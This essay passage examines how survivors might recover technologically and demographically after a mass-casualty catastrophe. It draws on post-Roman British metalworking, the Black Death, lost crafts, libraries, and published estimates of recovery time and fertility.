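Some historians and archaeologists see more continuity. Loveluck, Millett and colleagues studied a six-metre core of sediment from an old river channel near a Roman town in Yorkshire (*Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700*, 2025). Smoke from metalworking settled on each layer of mud, so the metal in a layer roughly indicates how much metalworking was going on when it formed. They compared the metals with titanium, which comes from ordinary soil, to remove the effect of natural dust.

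Between 1100 and 1700, pollution in the core roughly tracks written records of mining, which gives some confidence in the older layers. Those layers suggest that ironworking declined only slightly after Roman rule ended, grew until the mid-500s, fell sharply in the later 500s and recovered in the early 600s. Loveluck and colleagues therefore reject the idea of total collapse and propose that "islands" of metalworkers survived.

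The dates before 1100 have wide margins of error. The core is also weaker evidence of smelting than of metalworking in general. Iron and arsenic typically rise and fall together at iron-smelting sites, but at Aldborough they do so only from the early 500s. Some of the iron in the layers from the 400s may have come from smiths reworking scrap.

Fleming and Loveluck could both be right about different regions, because the earlier evidence of collapse comes mainly from the south, as Chemistry World notes. Martin Millett, who worked on the Aldborough study, has himself called Fleming's book "extremely important". Archaeologists still debate whether town life at Wroxeter, near the Welsh border, continued into the 500s or later, and *Wroxeter and the end of Roman Britain* examines this case.

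A review of Fleming's book, *The Material Fall of Roman Britain, 300–525 CE* (2023), adds that most households in Roman Britain never had stone buildings, and suggests that "change" may be a better word than "fall". This is a fair point about farmers who had always lived in timber houses, but it applies less to nails and pots, which ordinary people had used every day.

### Half of Europe dies and the crafts survive

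The Black Death is closer to depopulation by an engineered pandemic, because it killed people and left their buildings and tools intact. According to estimates that Rodriguez cites, it killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans, with most of the deaths occurring within about five years. England lost perhaps half its people.

English crafts, courts, markets and the Church survived the Black Death. At Aldborough, iron pollution drops sharply in about 1351, but written records show Yorkshire's lead production booming again from the 1370s. Survivors also inherited more land and equipment per person. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) cite evidence in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that ordinary people's living standards rose. Rodriguez notes disagreement about how long this lasted, since the economic historian Gregory Clark found that the gains had disappeared within a century.

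Fourteenth-century England kept its skills after losing about half its people, while southern Britain lost many of its skills around 400 without any known disaster on that scale. This suggests that the loss of trade and specialists mattered more than the number of deaths. Aldborough fits this fairly well. Its metalworkers carried on without Roman government, and production crashed in the later 500s, which plague may have caused, but was growing again within about fifty years.

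The comparison becomes much weaker at higher death tolls. If half of a craft's practitioners die, the rest can still train apprentices, but if 99% die, there may be nobody left who can teach it. A pandemic that severe would destroy trade and kill the specialists at the same time.

### When scrap is easier than ore

Salvage may also have slowed the return of smelting. Making new iron took days of work and many times its weight in charcoal, while a smith could reforge an old clamp in an afternoon. As long as people could find clamps, they had little reason to learn to smelt. Once the last experienced smelters had died, starting again would have been much harder.

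Events in the 1530s support part of this explanation. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries, and lead from their roofs flooded the market. This made it "uneconomical to make fresh metal", Loveluck says in Antiquity's *Britain's economy did not collapse after the Romans left* (2025). Production fell and did not recover until the 1560s. That gap of about 25 years was short enough for some experienced smelters to return to work, whereas the gap in southern Britain after Rome lasted about two centuries.

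But it is unclear how much of the post-Roman delay was due to scrap. Fleming describes people recycling to make up for production that was already declining. Smelting also began to grow again in the 600s, while people were still collecting Roman metal.

Modern survivors would have far more scrap. Rich countries have roughly 10 tonnes of steel in use per person, so if 1% of people survived, each would have about 1,000 tonnes. If 1% of the steel rusted away each year and the population grew by 1% a year, the supply would take about 345 years to fall to one tonne per person. By then, the last experienced smelters would have been dead for many generations. A town could preserve the skill by having apprentices smelt a little ore every few years, even though it didn't need the iron.

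### Lost arts and surviving books

Leftover objects can also speed up relearning. Rodriguez expects survivors to benefit from a demonstration effect, in which people adopt a technique after seeing that it works, but she also gives exceptions. *The Disappearance of Useful Arts* (1912), by the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, reports that the people of the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, had lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes, and that pottery and the bow and arrow had disappeared from other Pacific islands. Rivers suggested that an art could end when a small group of craftsmen died, especially if their work involved rites that nobody else could perform.

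A small population can lose a skill even if the experts have time to teach it. Most learners end up worse than their teacher. In a large group a few do better, and the next generation can learn from them. In a small group there may be no such learner, so skill declines. Joseph Henrich calls this the Tasmanian effect and has expressed it in a formula for the average change in skill per generation:

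change = −*α* + *β* · (0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of learners, *α* is how far a typical learner falls short of the best teacher, and *β* is how much learners vary. For a fairly easy skill, with *α* five times *β*, about 83 learners are enough to prevent decline. A hard skill, with *α* ten times *β*, needs about 12,400. A group of 1,000 would therefore keep the easy skill but gradually lose the hard one. Other anthropologists dispute how well the model fits real societies, including Tasmania.

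Rodriguez argues that books improve these odds. About 900,000 of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries are in countries without nuclear weapons, so even a nuclear war should leave many libraries standing. A pandemic would initially leave all of them standing. If 1% of people survived, there would be one library for every 31 survivors, though many would be small school libraries. Damp and fire would destroy some books quickly, but those in dry places could last for centuries. About 80,000 libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and are unlikely to be involved in a nuclear war.

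After the first atomic bomb test, Harvard's president, James Conant, worried that people could lose knowledge as they had after the fall of Rome. He asked his chief librarian about microfilming important books and burying ten copies around the country. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it, partly because they expected libraries in university towns to survive.

Books were not enough to preserve the Roman skill of building in concrete. Rodriguez writes that people mostly lost the ability until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. (The date is rather late, since engineers were already making cement that set under water in the 1750s.) She attributes the loss to a lack of books, but the Roman architect Vitruvius had described how to make concrete that set under water, and monks kept copying his text, though for centuries few builders used his instructions.

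Living teachers did more. In 674 Benedict Biscop, an English abbot who wanted a stone church, brought masons from Gaul. He later sent for glassmakers, who taught their craft to local people, according to the monk Bede. Survivors of a worldwide pandemic might have no craftsmen abroad to send for, so they would need to rely more on books and keep teaching their children to read. It would help that thousands of printed copies of most useful manuals already exist.

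### Centuries or millennia to recover

Rodriguez's best guess is that people who had fallen back to hunting and gathering would take 100 to 3,700 years to rebuild an industrial society. Her pessimistic estimate is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

She assumes that farming would return within years if the climate stayed stable, and treats industrialisation as a matter of chance. If the average wait is *m* years, the chance that it has happened after *t* years is

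*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

For the best guess *m* is about 10,000 years, roughly the time it took from the first farms to the first factories. For the pessimistic guess, which assumes that Britain's industrial revolution was a lucky accident, *m* is about 90,000. She then estimates how much faster people would go the second time:

| Factor | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, minus used-up natural resources | 0.5–1.5 times |
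| Books and other knowledge | 1.1–2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1–3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5–10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9–1 times |

Rodriguez says she added these factors up, but her total of 3 to 90 comes from multiplying them. Her best guess of 111 to about 3,700 years comes from dividing 10,000 years by 90 and by 2.7. This treats the 10,000 years as fixed, but her own formula gives the wait a 90% chance of falling between 500 and 30,000 years, so the full range would be about 6 to 11,000 years.

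Most of the speed-up comes from institutions, a factor she calls very speculative. Without it, the best guess becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years. Post-Roman Britain weakens the case for including it, since the state and the money economy disappeared there within a generation or so.

She warns that parts of the draft, written in 2019 and 2020, are likely to be "substantially wrong". She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder.

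Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that recovery would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, by adding typical times for three stages. Going from hunting and gathering to early farming takes about 2,000 years, based mainly on archaeological dates. Reaching a complex pre-industrial state takes another 2,500, based on histories of 23 regions. Industrialising takes about 500, judging by how the share of people working in farming fell. These times assume favourable conditions, and Jehn is quite uncertain whether people would get through the last stage.

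Survivors might run short of fuel, because people have already used much of the coal that is easy to reach. Rodriguez replies that a single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. But that mine used enormous machines, and survivors with shovels would dig far more slowly.

Several readers of Rodriguez's draft expect a much faster recovery. One guesses it would take about 200 years, because in the past most of the time went into inventing things, and survivors would already know what was possible. Another argues that poor countries catching up with rich ones are a better guide than early history. Jehn notes that China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but thinks survivors would be slower because they could not learn from countries that had already industrialised.

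Survivors of a pandemic would probably not start as hunter-gatherers, since they would have seeds, tools and fields. If they kept farming and reading, only Jehn's last stage would apply. A range of 50 to 500 years then seems reasonable, though the low end requires a large group with plenty of surviving specialists. Commercial iron smelting took more than 300 years to return to southern Britain, even though people across the Channel had never forgotten how.

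### Whether the population would grow back

Rodriguez puts the chance of eventual recovery at 97% to 99.99%, but this mainly compares the recovery time with the risk of a natural disaster killing everyone first. It relies on the population growing back. Alexandrie and Eden examined three models of how many children people have after a disaster that kills people and spares their equipment. Only one guarantees a rebound:

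- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, so they can raise more children until the land fills up again.
- In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh the cost of children, including the working time they give up. Higher wages make parents richer but also make their time more valuable, so births could rise or fall. In one version, the population ends up permanently smaller by an even larger percentage than the disaster killed.
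- In the social model, people aim for the family size that is normal around them. If that was small before the disaster, it may stay small.

Small differences in family size compound over generations. Suppose 80 million people survive and women need to average 2.1 children to keep the population steady. After four generations, the population would be about 27 million if women averaged 1.6 children, and about 330 million if they averaged three.

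Spears and Geruso warn in *With a Whimper* (2023) that birth rates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population quickly even without a disaster. According to Geruso's *Depopulation and Longtermism*, if the whole world had the US birth rate, annual births would fall from 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350. Spears and Geruso see no force that would automatically bring the average back to two children. They also doubt that a much smaller population could sustain technical progress, since fewer people would be coming up with ideas. Karpf objects in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb* that they dismiss the possibility that later generations will want more children.

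That objection would be stronger after a catastrophe. Modern contraceptives would run out or expire, pensions would disappear, and children could help on farms, so the Malthusian model might describe survivors better than it describes people today. But more children would die, so keeping the population steady would take more births.

Even a farming society with plenty of spare land can take centuries to regain its population. England had nearly 5 million people before the Black Death and only about 2 million a century later, largely because plague kept returning. It did not reach 5 million again until the 1600s. An engineered pathogen that kept circulating among survivors could slow recovery in the same way.
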